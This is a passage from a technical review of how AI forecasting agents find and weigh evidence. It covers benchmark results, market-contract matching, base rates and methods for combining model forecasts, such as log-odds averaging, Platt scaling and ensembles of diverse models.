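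But the two conditions differed in more than the facts available. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents produced the summaries by searching the live web in October 2025. The BTF-2 agents searched stored pages instead. GPT-5 did the research behind the best forecasts, so another model had already decided which facts to keep and how to present them. A model working from a summary also answered in one step, while an agent doing its own research had up to ten rounds to reconsider, notice a gap and follow it up. Working from summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 may have lost useful facts, time to think, or both.

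We can therefore conclude only that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at turning these summaries into probabilities under a short prompt, not that it has better judgement in general. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini the same summaries with a longer prompt of forecasting advice, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. Since it had no new evidence, at least 0.012 of its original score came from using the existing evidence poorly.

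The original study by Bosse and colleagues also varied the forecaster and the evidence separately. Three models forecast from GPT-5's research and scored 0.134 (Gemini 3 Pro), 0.149 (GPT-5) and 0.155 (GPT-5 Mini), a range of 0.021. The researchers then split each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones, had GPT-5 research and forecast those, and added the results to what Gemini 3 Pro read. Its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a gain of 0.009 that is not quite significant. The additional research also took place two days later and included GPT-5's forecasts as well as facts, so new evidence may explain only part of the gain.

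### What went wrong in FABench

On FABench, search corrected the models on 41 questions and misled them on 11. On another 76 questions, the models did worse than a constant 50% forecast both with and without search, and no model beat that forecast on 28 of those.

The forecasts on these 76 questions were not all mistakes. Together with the 11 questions on which search misled the models, they make up 30% of the set, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who was typically 70% sure would also be on the wrong side of 50% on about 30% of questions. To find actual errors, Wang and colleagues read the research records for eight questions and described three recurring problems.

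On one question, agents trusted an unofficial report over a newer official statement. The question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September 2026. With only the news archive, every model put the probability of a launch at 40% or less. With only the screened web, four models put it between 50% and 75%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than the programme head's more recent statement that the flight would take place at the end of 2026 or later. No launch took place. When the models could search both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 30%.

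In another case, the agents accepted a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. The question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, and the models put the chance at 72% to 99%. Industry forecasts were well above the threshold, and some agents found more pessimistic ones but treated them as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. The models may have been too confident, but it is hard to say that they missed or misread a public fact.

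The third problem was that agents applied correct evidence to the wrong case. They were asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. They read that a gold coin would take many months to produce and assumed the same of every Trump coin, but the Mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. Search lowered every model's forecast, to 35% or less when both sources were available. The agents reasoned badly from the gold coin's timetable, but they also didn't know about the fast track, which may not have been public.

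Wang and colleagues present all three as problems in how agents weigh and apply evidence, but only the space launch is a clear case of misreading. Eight questions are too few to show how common each problem is. Search misled the models on 11 questions, and 7 of those were about finance, which none of these examples covers.

### Which questions and which models

Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. ForecastGym's models fell furthest behind on album sales, review scores and awards, where a specific figure or report can nearly answer the question and traders may already have it. BTF-2 has more questions about policy and diplomacy, and its expert reviewers found that agents misjudged leaders' intentions, which can remain unclear even after an agent has read all their public statements.

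Whether finding evidence is a weakness also depends on the model. It was for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which discriminated better when someone else had done the research, but Claude Opus 4.6 discriminated worse. Newer models have since overtaken all four. If the newer models read evidence more accurately, as GPT-6 Sol did in the study of research topics, missing facts should make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

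On present evidence, missing public facts seems to hurt agents' forecasts more than misreading them, at least on questions that close within two weeks. But misreading still accounts for roughly a quarter of the combined loss in ForecastGym's labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from a better prompt than Gemini 3 Pro did from extra research.

### An experiment that would settle it

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with planted evidence, so the researchers know exactly what an agent should find. In each of its 279 tasks, an agent forecasts a series of numbers, such as passenger traffic or electricity demand. The researchers split the facts that would improve each forecast across several documents, then mixed these with 6,975 misleading or irrelevant ones. A misleading document might describe the right place but the wrong period. Forecasts improved substantially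 when the model received the right facts directly. However, most research agents found less than 5% of those facts, and more than 70% of their citations were to the misleading or irrelevant documents. Some forecasts were worse with the agents' research than with none.

This result supports the missing-evidence view less strongly than it appears to, because choosing a document about the wrong period is itself an error of judgement. The documents are also synthetic, and the researchers designed them to mislead, so an agent that fails here might do better with ordinary news.

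A fairer test would have several agents research the same real, open questions and save everything they read. Every model would then forecast from each agent's record, and from all the records pooled, with the same prompt and limit on reasoning. Missing evidence would be the larger problem if scores depended mostly on whose research a model read, while poor judgement would be the larger problem if they depended mostly on which model made the forecast. People who did not know the outcomes could mark the most important facts in each record, which would avoid the hindsight in ForecastGym's labels.

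Wu and colleagues have shown that swapping research records is practical, although they swapped them between tasks rather than between models. They gave each model the research it had done to describe a recent change and asked it to forecast the next one. Three of the four models forecast less accurately than they had from research done for the forecast, so the choice of evidence affected accuracy even when the model stayed the same. BTF-2 would be large enough for the full experiment, with records swapped between models, since it can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. At the costs Liptay and colleagues report, four agents could research all 1,417 questions for about $1,700.

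## How well agents find forecasts, expert opinion, market prices, models and base rates

News searches turn up some market prices, expert forecasts, model results and base rates by chance, but an agent that wants all of them has to look in several places. Researchers have measured how well agents find some of these more than others, and have hardly measured how well they find market prices, even though prices have been more accurate than agents' forecasts in all the larger tests.

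### Finding a contract on the same event

To use a market price, an agent has to find a contract on its event and then read the rules to check that the contract matches its question, because the title alone can mislead. *Semantic Trading* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) gives "Will X happen by November 30?" and "Will X happen in November?" as an example of near-duplicates. If both contracts open in early October and X happens on 20 October, the first should settle yes but the second could settle no.

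In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for related contracts among 102,275 events from ten prediction markets, excluding sport. A program kept only pairs from different platforms that had the same subject category and overlapping dates. For each event, it picked the 20 others with the most similar text, and a language model compared their settlement rules with the event's. About 6% of events had a related contract on another platform. Some pairs were equivalent, and in others one event was a special case of the other. For example, if J.D. Vance wins the 2028 US presidential election, a Republican wins it.

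The matching was accurate by the researchers' own checks. The false-positive rate was below 2%, and a person who labelled 1,000 of the harder pairs agreed closely with the program. But in one case both wrongly matched Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on New York City's highest temperature. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations often record different temperatures.

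A language model can evidently compare two sets of rules well when a program puts them side by side. A forecasting agent has a harder job because it usually starts from a question that somebody wrote without any contract in mind. Few of the questions that Wang and colleagues generated had a corresponding contract, and nearly all of those contracts had slightly different rules from the question, so an agent that finds a contract will usually find one that is only a near match.

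Capponi and colleagues tested whether an agent could find looser links between contracts. They sorted 778 Polymarket markets that settled in 2025 into groups of about ten and had a language model propose pairs that were very likely to have the same outcome or opposite outcomes. The model was right about 60% to 70% of the time, which may not be much better than guessing. If only 22% of markets resolve yes, as in the Polymarket set that Wang and colleagues assembled, two unrelated markets have the same outcome 66% of the time. However, a simple trading rule based on the pairs returned about 20% on average, which suggests that the links contained some information.

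Companies now offer agents tools for this search. GDELT Cloud, a data service, has one that takes a question in plain language and returns contracts with their prices, trading volumes and settlement rules. According to its guide, users should read the rules before citing a price and say when a contract is only a proxy for the question. The guide gives no figures for how often the tool finds the right contract. Capponi and colleagues also mention Perplexity, a search company that shows Kalshi odds in its answers, and an open-source toolkit that connects agents to Polymarket's data.

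### Turning a related contract into evidence

An agent can use a market contract that nearly matches its question. FABench includes a question on whether India would launch Gaganyaan G1 between 1 July and 15 September 2026. Suppose an agent finds no contract with that deadline, but finds one on a launch by 31 December that sells for 40 cents (an invented price). A launch by 15 September would also satisfy the December contract, so its probability should be no higher than about 40%.

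The agent then must estimate how much of that 40% falls before the earlier deadline. If it knows nothing about the timing, it can assume that the chance of a launch is the same each day until the rocket launches. The chance of no launch in 183 days is 0.6, so the chance of none in the first 76 days is 0.6 to the power of 76/183, or 0.81. That leaves a 19% chance of a launch by 15 September.

But the agent could also have found that the head of the programme had said the flight would happen at the end of 2026 or later. Nearly all of the 40% therefore belongs after 15 September, and a forecast of about 3% would have been sensible. No launch took place by the deadline. Copying the contract's price would have scored 0.16, the equal-chance assumption 0.036, and the 3% forecast 0.001.

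A difference in the settlement rule can remove the ceiling. Suppose the contract counts only flights that reach orbit, and four in five launches do. A 40% chance of a successful flight by December then implies a 50% chance of a launch by then. An agent that read only the contract's title would wrongly treat 40% as the maximum chance of a launch.

Proxies need even more care. GDELT Cloud's guide says that no contract directly covers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and suggests contracts on whether the US government will issue its highest travel warning for the island. An invasion would almost certainly bring such a warning, so the price gives a rough ceiling on the probability of invasion if the deadlines match. But a blockade or a military scare could also bring a warning, so the agent still needs to estimate how likely an invasion would be if a warning were issued, and the market doesn't supply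 that estimate.

The choice of platform matters much less. Gebele and Matthes found that prices for equivalent contracts on different platforms typically differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs, even in busy markets. An error of three percentage points adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score.

### Why tests rarely measure the search for prices

Most test designers hide market prices so that agents cannot copy them, as in FABench (Wang and colleagues) and ForecastGym (Tao and colleagues). *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,568 events from Polymarket but lets agents search only a news archive. ForecastBench supplies the price, so agents don't need to look for it.

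So none of these tests shows how often agents would find a relevant contract if they were free to search for one, or whether they would read its rules.

The limited evidence on whether agents find market prices is mixed. In ForecastGym, 6.5% of all search results showed the market price for the question itself, although none of the queries specifically sought prices. That is about 8,500 results, or an average of three to four each time a service's results were stored for a question. Prices are easy to find when the question has the same wording as a contract. But the agent that researched the Nigerian strike never looked for a price, and neither did the small model that forecast whether Donald Trump would meet Iran.

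Researchers could fairly easily build a direct test from pairs of contracts like those of Gebele and Matthes, who plan to release their data. The researchers would give an agent one contract as its question, hide that contract from its search, and let it search the other platforms freely. They would score whether the agent found the other contract and whether it correctly described any difference in deadline, threshold or settling rule. If they used only pairs with different rules, copying the price would not be enough.

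### Expert opinion

Experts publish their views as named forecasts, surveys, averages of analysts' estimates and reports by superforecaster teams. Many experts give a single expected number, so an agent often has to convert what it finds into the probability that the question asks for.

An agent needs economists' record of errors as well as their forecast. Suppose the question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The estimate is published to one decimal place, so growth before rounding must be at least 0.65%. If economists expect 0.3% on average and their past forecasts have typically missed by 0.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), growth would have to be 1.75 standard deviations above the forecast. The probability of that is about 4% if the errors follow a bell curve. If the typical miss is 0.3 points, the probability is 12%.

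None of these studies has counted how often agents find either one. Agents have found expert forecasts on the open web in individual runs. FABench's agents found industry forecasts for the opening weekend of *Moana*, and ForecastGym's searches returned sales projections for a new album. The researchers discussed these forecasts because they were wrong, so the two cases are weak evidence of how useful expert forecasts usually are.

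Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an agent's forecast on a question with few past cases to count, where expert opinion matters more. The author asked FutureSearch's agent whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, as the people behind a new philanthropic project hope. After five minutes and $8 of research, the agent answered 7% and cited 212 sources. It had found that experts didn't expect a cold vaccine within five years, that a product was at least five to seven years away under the project's own plan, and that a 2025 trial of germ-killing ultraviolet light had found no significant reduction in infections. A rival company's agent gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

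Nobody will know until 2040 whether the three forecasts are right, although it is reassuring that they are close. The number of sources is also not very informative. If a hundred of the 212 pages repeat what one virologist told a news agency, those hundred pages provide little more evidence than one page would.

Current tests partly remove this problem for the agent. Tao and colleagues merge near-identical results so that repeated coverage doesn't look like extra evidence, and Ye and colleagues delete near-verbatim copies of articles. Both steps make sense for a benchmark, but an agent on the open web has to spot the copies itself. Neither step removes the duplication in the harder case, where ten differently worded articles all rely on the same analyst.

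Agents also have to judge which sources to trust. In one recorded failure, on the Gaganyaan question, several models believed a social-media report rather than the head of the programme. Subject expertise can be a better guide than general forecasting skill. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. Its author did not fully accept the two agents' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI development.

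*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how agents choose sources, because it scores the evidence an agent cites as well as its probability. In its experiments, correct forecasts by agents that first drew a graph of causes and events relied more on relevant sources and key events. But a relevant article can still quote someone who knows little about the subject.

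A test can also remove expert forecasts by mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a rival test, Agentic Time Machine, whose leakage filter is given the answer to each question. The filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. FABench's filter checks only when a page became public, so it lets earlier forecasts through.

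That makes FABench a good place to look for the missing numbers. Wang and colleagues kept complete records of the agents' research and will share them with teams that ask. Analysts publish estimates before most large companies' results and most major economic statistics, so someone could take the questions on those topics and count how often each agent opened an estimate and looked up its past accuracy. A small experiment could test whether agents notice when articles repeat the same source. Half the agents would read ten articles based on ten independent analysts, and the other half would read ten articles that all quote the same analyst. If the two groups moved their forecasts equally far, the agents would be failing to notice the repetition.

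### Statistical models

An agent can look up a forecast from a statistical model, run an existing model on new data, or write its own model.

Research groups and public agencies publish model forecasts of elections, epidemics, seasonal weather, economic growth and armed conflict. To use one, an agent has to find the latest version from before the cutoff date, check that it covers the right place and period, and convert it to the question's threshold. Many of these forecasts are in dashboards or data files, which a text search may not reach. None of the studies discussed here measures how often agents complete these steps.

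FABench's weather questions weakly suggest that agents are not good at finding useful forecasts. With both the archive and the web available, the eight models averaged 49.8 on the Brier Index, slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast. But there were only 13 questions, and if their thresholds were close to the long-run average, a good climate model would also have given probabilities of about 50%. Scoring a published seasonal outlook on the same questions would show whether the agents missed something useful.

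There is more research on agents that run models. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey it in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and find little evidence that language models extend a series of numbers better than specialised models do. In one experiment they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Many designers have responded by having the language model read the news and plan, while a numerical model makes the forecast. One such system, CastFlow, cycles through planning, acting, forecasting and reflecting, with a specialised forecaster producing the numbers.

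Other agents write their own models. An agent called SEA-TS writes forecasting programs, tests them on held-back past data, and revises the ones that do best. This gives it immediate feedback, which an agent forecasting a one-off event doesn't get. But Xu and colleagues warn that after many rounds on the same held-back data, the program that scores best may fit that data by luck.

Most of these systems are given the right data, whereas the agents discussed so far in this report have to notice for themselves that a question calls for a model. *Forecast-Dojo* gives agents that opportunity by letting them run Python code for calculations, base rates and simulations as well as search the news. All 12 language models that Ye and colleagues tested forecast better with these tools than without, but they do not report how much of the gain came from the code. They also kept only questions on which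 the news archive had enough evidence for an informed forecast, which favours search. Running the same questions with search alone would show how much the code adds.

Numerical models miss whatever is not in the numbers, such as a planned strike or a power station's maintenance schedule. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang and colleagues tested whether research agents could supply this context. Five agents searched the same collection of documents, and two forecasters used what the agents found: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working directly from the numbers and text, and MoiraiAgent, a specialised forecasting agent that also runs on Gemini. The last two columns show the forecasters' errors.

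| Context supplied | Useful facts found | Right documents found | Gemini's error | MoiraiAgent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Original description of the situation | – | – | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Research by Codex | 27.9% | 50.6% | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Research by OpenDR | 4.3% | 9.7% | 0.566 | 0.421 |
| Research by a simple retrieval system | 3.9% | 9.9% | 0.610 | 0.548 |
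| Research by DrBench | 3.4% | 9.7% | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| Research by Bench2Future | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.649 | 0.539 |

Giving MoiraiAgent the right context cut its error by 36%. Research by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the error by 10%, and research by each of the other four agents increased it. Codex found half of the right documents but reported little more than a quarter of the useful facts, so it lost much of the useful information between finding a page and summarising it.

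Tang and colleagues planted five kinds of misleading or irrelevant document in roughly equal numbers, but the agents were mostly misled by those that misdescribed the series' past, for instance by reporting a trend that never happened. The agents could have rejected these by comparing the text with the numbers they already had.

*Dr-CiK* does not test whether agents can find a published model's forecast, because its collection contains only written documents, without tables or raw data. A test could use unresolved questions on which a public model issues a forecast on a known date. Researchers could then check whether the agent found the latest version, read the right figure and converted it correctly, without waiting for the outcome.

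### Base rates

To find a base rate, an agent chooses a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and counts how many had the outcome in question. A narrower class resembles the current case more closely but contains fewer examples, which makes the rate less certain. If three out of four similar disputes ended in a strike, the rate is 75% with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If 30 out of 40 did, the rate is the same but the standard error is about 7 points.

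FABench's question on the Bank of Korea shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Without search, the models relied on the bank's long record of holding its interest rate. Meetings that follow a split vote and rising inflation would have been a better reference class, but the models could choose it only after reading about the vote.

Agents are known to struggle with base rates. Alur and colleagues found that separate runs of the same agent often gave different answers, and they list relying too heavily on a wrong base rate among the causes. When their supervising agent searched for facts to settle the disagreements, it often looked up a base rate, which suggests that the first agents had either not looked for one or had found different ones. The agent in the Nigerian case also gave a base rate that it had never looked up.

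A program can calculate base rates for many questions about data series. Wang's method, which uses the share of past periods in which a series rose, did about as well as searching stored evidence. Base rates for one-off political or legal events are harder to calculate because someone first has to assemble a list of comparable cases. None of these studies has checked agents' counts against a correct list.

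### ForecastGym's four kinds of search

Tao and colleagues come closest to measuring how well agents find base rates, because their query plan includes searches for base rates as well as the rule for settling the question, current news and counterevidence. The model that planned the queries also rated how well each search service's results covered these four needs, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Tavily received 0.68, Exa and Parallel 0.64, and Serper 0.53.

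The planner gave these ratings before anyone knew the outcomes, so hindsight could not affect them. But it was rating the results of its own queries. Tao and colleagues also report only one figure per service, which combines current news, base rates and counterevidence, so a service that returned excellent news but no useful base rates could still get a decent rating. They leave the settling rule out of the figure because, they argue, evidence about how a question will settle rarely exists in advance.

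Tao and colleagues sent 14,377 queries, 9,816 of them in the first round. The other 4,561 were follow-ups, about 1.9 for each service at each collection, which is close to the maximum of two. Either the first round nearly always left a gap, or the planner sent follow-ups whether or not they were needed.

It is also unclear how much these ratings matter for accuracy. Serper had the lowest rating and led to the worst forecasts, but forecasts made with Tavily were no better than those made with Exa or Parallel, despite its higher rating. The mix of query types behind a set of results had almost no relationship with the score (no correlation was above 0.11). Base rates could still be useful, because a query for one may return articles that mention past cases without counting them, and the forecasting models could neither open the full pages nor run a count.

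Tao and colleagues could easily improve their ratings by scoring each kind of search separately, using the results they have already stored. To test properly how well agents find base rates, researchers would ask each agent to name its reference class, list the cases and give the count, then have people check the list against public records. That would show whether the agent chose a sensible class, missed cases or made up the number.

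## How agents combine sources into one probability

Suppose an agent's research suggests a 60% chance of an event, while a market contract on the same event sells for 30 cents, which implies a 30% chance. Because the market has the better record, the agent gives the market price two thirds of the weight and its own estimate one third. The simple weighted average is 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 60%, or 40%.

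The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, and 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Their weighted average is −0.43, which converts back to 39%. The two methods differ much more near 0% and 100%. An equal mix of 1% and 50% is 25.5% by simple averaging but only 9% by log-odds, because 1% has log-odds of −4.6, which pulls the average down sharply.

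Averaging log-odds works badly when forecasters give extreme probabilities without good reason. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast without search. On 94 questions that settled after the models' training data ended, the ten larger models scored 0.360 with log-odds averaging and 0.312 with simple averaging (lower is better), both worse than always saying 50%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found a small advantage for log-odds averaging with agents that did search.

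### Counting the same report twice

An agent has to combine pieces of evidence as well as finished forecasts. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. If the starting probability is 20%, the odds are 0.25, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. If the agent then reads a reprint of the report, the probability should stay at 43% because the reprint contains nothing new. Counting the reprint as independent evidence would wrongly triple the odds again to 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

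*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to prevent this mistake. A language model reads each piece of evidence without seeing the rest, labels how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer, and identifies its source. A program keeps one item per source, turns the labels into likelihoods and combines them with a starting probability. Anyone can then remove an item and recalculate the forecast to see how much that item mattered.

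The method did better on most measures than a single prompt containing all the same evidence. But the test questions included information-seeking and web-browsing tasks as well as forecasts, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting than it might seem.

Murphy tried a similar approach on 80 ForecastBench questions and got a worse result. A model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a program multiplied the ratios of these ratings. The best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index. Forecasts scored 70.4 when the model revised its probability in its own words from the same search results, and 63.1 when the evidence was ignored. The explicit calculation therefore gained only about a third as much from the evidence as the model's own revision did.

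Murphy's calculation handled overlapping evidence by "tempering", which raises every likelihood ratio to a power below 1 (0.35 in the best version). In the example above, the report and its reprint would then raise the probability from 20% to 35% instead of 69%. But the report alone would raise it only to 27%, instead of the correct 43%. Tempering reduces the overcounting of copies but undercounts independent evidence. Keeping one item per source avoids this tradeoff, but only if the model can identify which articles share a source.

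### Averaging runs and resolving disagreements

Separate runs of the same agent follow different leads and give different answers, so the simplest improvement is to average several runs. For forecasts pᵢ with average p̄ and an outcome y,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The average of several forecasts has a lower (better) Brier score than the forecasts do on average, and the gap equals the variance of the forecasts. If two runs forecast 20% and 60% and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, or 0.40 on average. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36.

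Alur and colleagues measured the gain from averaging runs on ForecastBench questions. A single run scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, and the median did about as well, at 0.1138. By the formula, the drop from 0.1182 to 0.1140 means that the runs typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points. On MarketLiquid, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

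Averaging can also reduce the influence of the one run that noticed an important fact. In five separate runs, Murphy's agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run considered that the site used fixed map images, which its staff would have to redraw, and gave 28%. The other four missed this, and the average was 57%. The site did not make the change, so that run scored 0.08 and the average scored a worse 0.32.

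Alur and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise the better arguments by giving it ten forecasts with their reasoning and asking for one probability. It scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave a still worse score of 0.1191.

The supervising agent was more successful. It searches again where the runs disagree, then gives a new forecast with a confidence rating. The system uses the new forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the simple mean. This method scored 0.1125.

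The supervisor's lead over the mean, 0.0015, is hard to distinguish from chance. The same study's score for a single forecast varies by more than that between two comparisons, from 0.1182 to 0.1199. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests and found it worse than the mean. That version saw the reasoning from each run but not the probabilities. Murphy also does not mention a rule for falling back on the mean, and such a rule may have protected the original supervisor from bad revisions.

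### Correcting probabilities that are too close to 50%

Alur and colleagues found that their agent was too cautious. In one case, it forecast whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would last another month. It put the chance of the record surviving any given week at more than 99%, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events. The researchers suspect that models learn this habit when developers train them on human feedback.

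They corrected it with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form replaces a forecast p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by *a*. When *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. Alur and colleagues took *a* = √3, about 1.73, from earlier research. This value turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. Applying it to the mean of ten runs improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the supervisor's gain. When they fitted *a* to an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set may not suit another.

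An average can also need pushing outwards even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two agents start from 20% and each reads one report that triples the odds, so both say 43%. If they read the same report, 43% is right. If they read two independent reports, someone who had seen both would say 69%, but the average is still 43%. Researchers studying human forecasters identified this problem more than a decade ago, as Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. The right correction depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so no fixed value of a will suit every case.

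Other models need a different correction, or none. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found that GPT-5.4 mini overestimated the chance that events would happen. They therefore moved forecasts above 30% halfway towards that figure, and forecasts below it a fifth of the way. Their correction lowers an average forecast of 70% to 50%, while that of Alur and colleagues raises it to 81%. A builder who copied either correction without checking the agent's past forecasts could easily make its new forecasts worse.

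### The best combined forecaster on BTF-2

FutureSearch's stronger system, which beat every single agent on BTF-2, combines several of these methods. Liptay and colleagues compared it with its rivals on 1,367 of the questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | $0.55 |
| The same agent, second run | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.074 | $0.55 |
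| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 | $0.24 |
| Mean of four agents | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 | – |
| FutureSearch's stronger system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | $1.68 |

The four agents in the mean appear to be the four runs listed above it, which together cost $1.64. They scored 0.138 on average, and averaging their forecasts improved the score by 0.013, three times as much as Alur and colleagues gained from averaging ten runs of one agent. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that averaging different models helps more than averaging repeated runs of one. But most of the gain only made up for including weaker agents, since the mean was just 0.005 better than Claude Opus 4.6 alone, at three times the cost.

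The stronger system averages several runs of an agent and supplies forecasts on related questions. It also asks a longer-range version of the question first, looks for biases in the written rationales, and recalibrates forecasts against past results. Liptay and colleagues don't report how much each step contributed. In the table, the system has the same discrimination as the simple mean, meaning it was no better at telling which events would happen, but a much smaller calibration error. Its whole advantage over the mean therefore came from better-adjusted probabilities.

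### Why similar models add little to one another

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent ones. No number of them could be worth more than 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4.

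*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of one small model and 0.40 between models from different families. The questions were about common misconceptions instead of future events, so the figures may not carry over to forecasting.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions, which the models answered without search. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two perfect forecasters would both give 70% to an event with a 70% chance, and their errors would be identical whatever happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that models share a bias, although all three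 did tend to overestimate the chance of yes.

If models' errors are this similar, adding a model that makes different errors may improve the combined forecast more than adding a slightly more accurate one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the forecasting company Mantic in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and scored all 101 permitted combinations of five forecasts. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's own fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, even though Grok 4 was only the third-best model alone. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same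 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no margins of error.

Combining forecasts from larger groups of models has had mixed results. In an early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. In ForecastGym, where four models read the same search results, the mean of their forecasts was no better than the best single model's forecasts.

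Peng and colleagues used past ForecastBench results to learn a weight for each model, then looked for pairs of weaker models that could match a stronger one. They found such a pair in 11 of 16 groups, and in all 16 they found a pair that came within 5% of the strongest model's score. The groups averaged about 70 pairs, so some of the matches may have been due to chance. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

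Douven's learned weights improved the score of the 15-model crowd from 0.313 to 0.241, but they may have done so mostly by making the crowd less confident. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.250, achieving nearly 90% of that improvement. So although models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, and accurate models did not, the result may not be strong evidence for diversity.

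### Giving agents different evidence

Agents can also differ in what they read. If they all read and discuss the same pages, they may talk one another into the same mistake. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) warns that discussion can worsen shared biases, and that it may do no better than averaging if models exchange only numbers. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model.

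Li and colleagues designed a system called InfoDelphi to give each of three agents some evidence that the others don't have. Each question comes with up to 20 documents. All three agents read the more relevant half, and the system distributes the rest among them. After a first forecast, the agents exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not their probabilities. They then forecast again, and the system averages the results.

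The researchers tested this on PolyGym, a set of 250 Polymarket questions, and on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. These are the Brier scores:

| Method | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the overall share of yes outcomes | 0.178 | 0.229 |
| Same evidence, ordinary debate | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same evidence, arguments exchanged without probabilities | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Different evidence, arguments exchanged without probabilities | 0.165 | 0.221 |
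| The same, with forecasts pulled towards 30% | 0.158 | 0.201 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from agents having different evidence, and the FutureX results support this. On PolyGym, though, agents that all read the same evidence did just as well once they stopped exchanging probabilities. The benefit there may come from agents not copying one another's probabilities.

In the study, when agents had the same evidence and held an ordinary debate, one round removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Agents with different evidence converged much less.

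All three agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini and none searched, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents find their own evidence. Giving each agent a different search service would be an easy way to vary what they read, since the services in ForecastGym returned mostly different pages.

### Combining evidence over time

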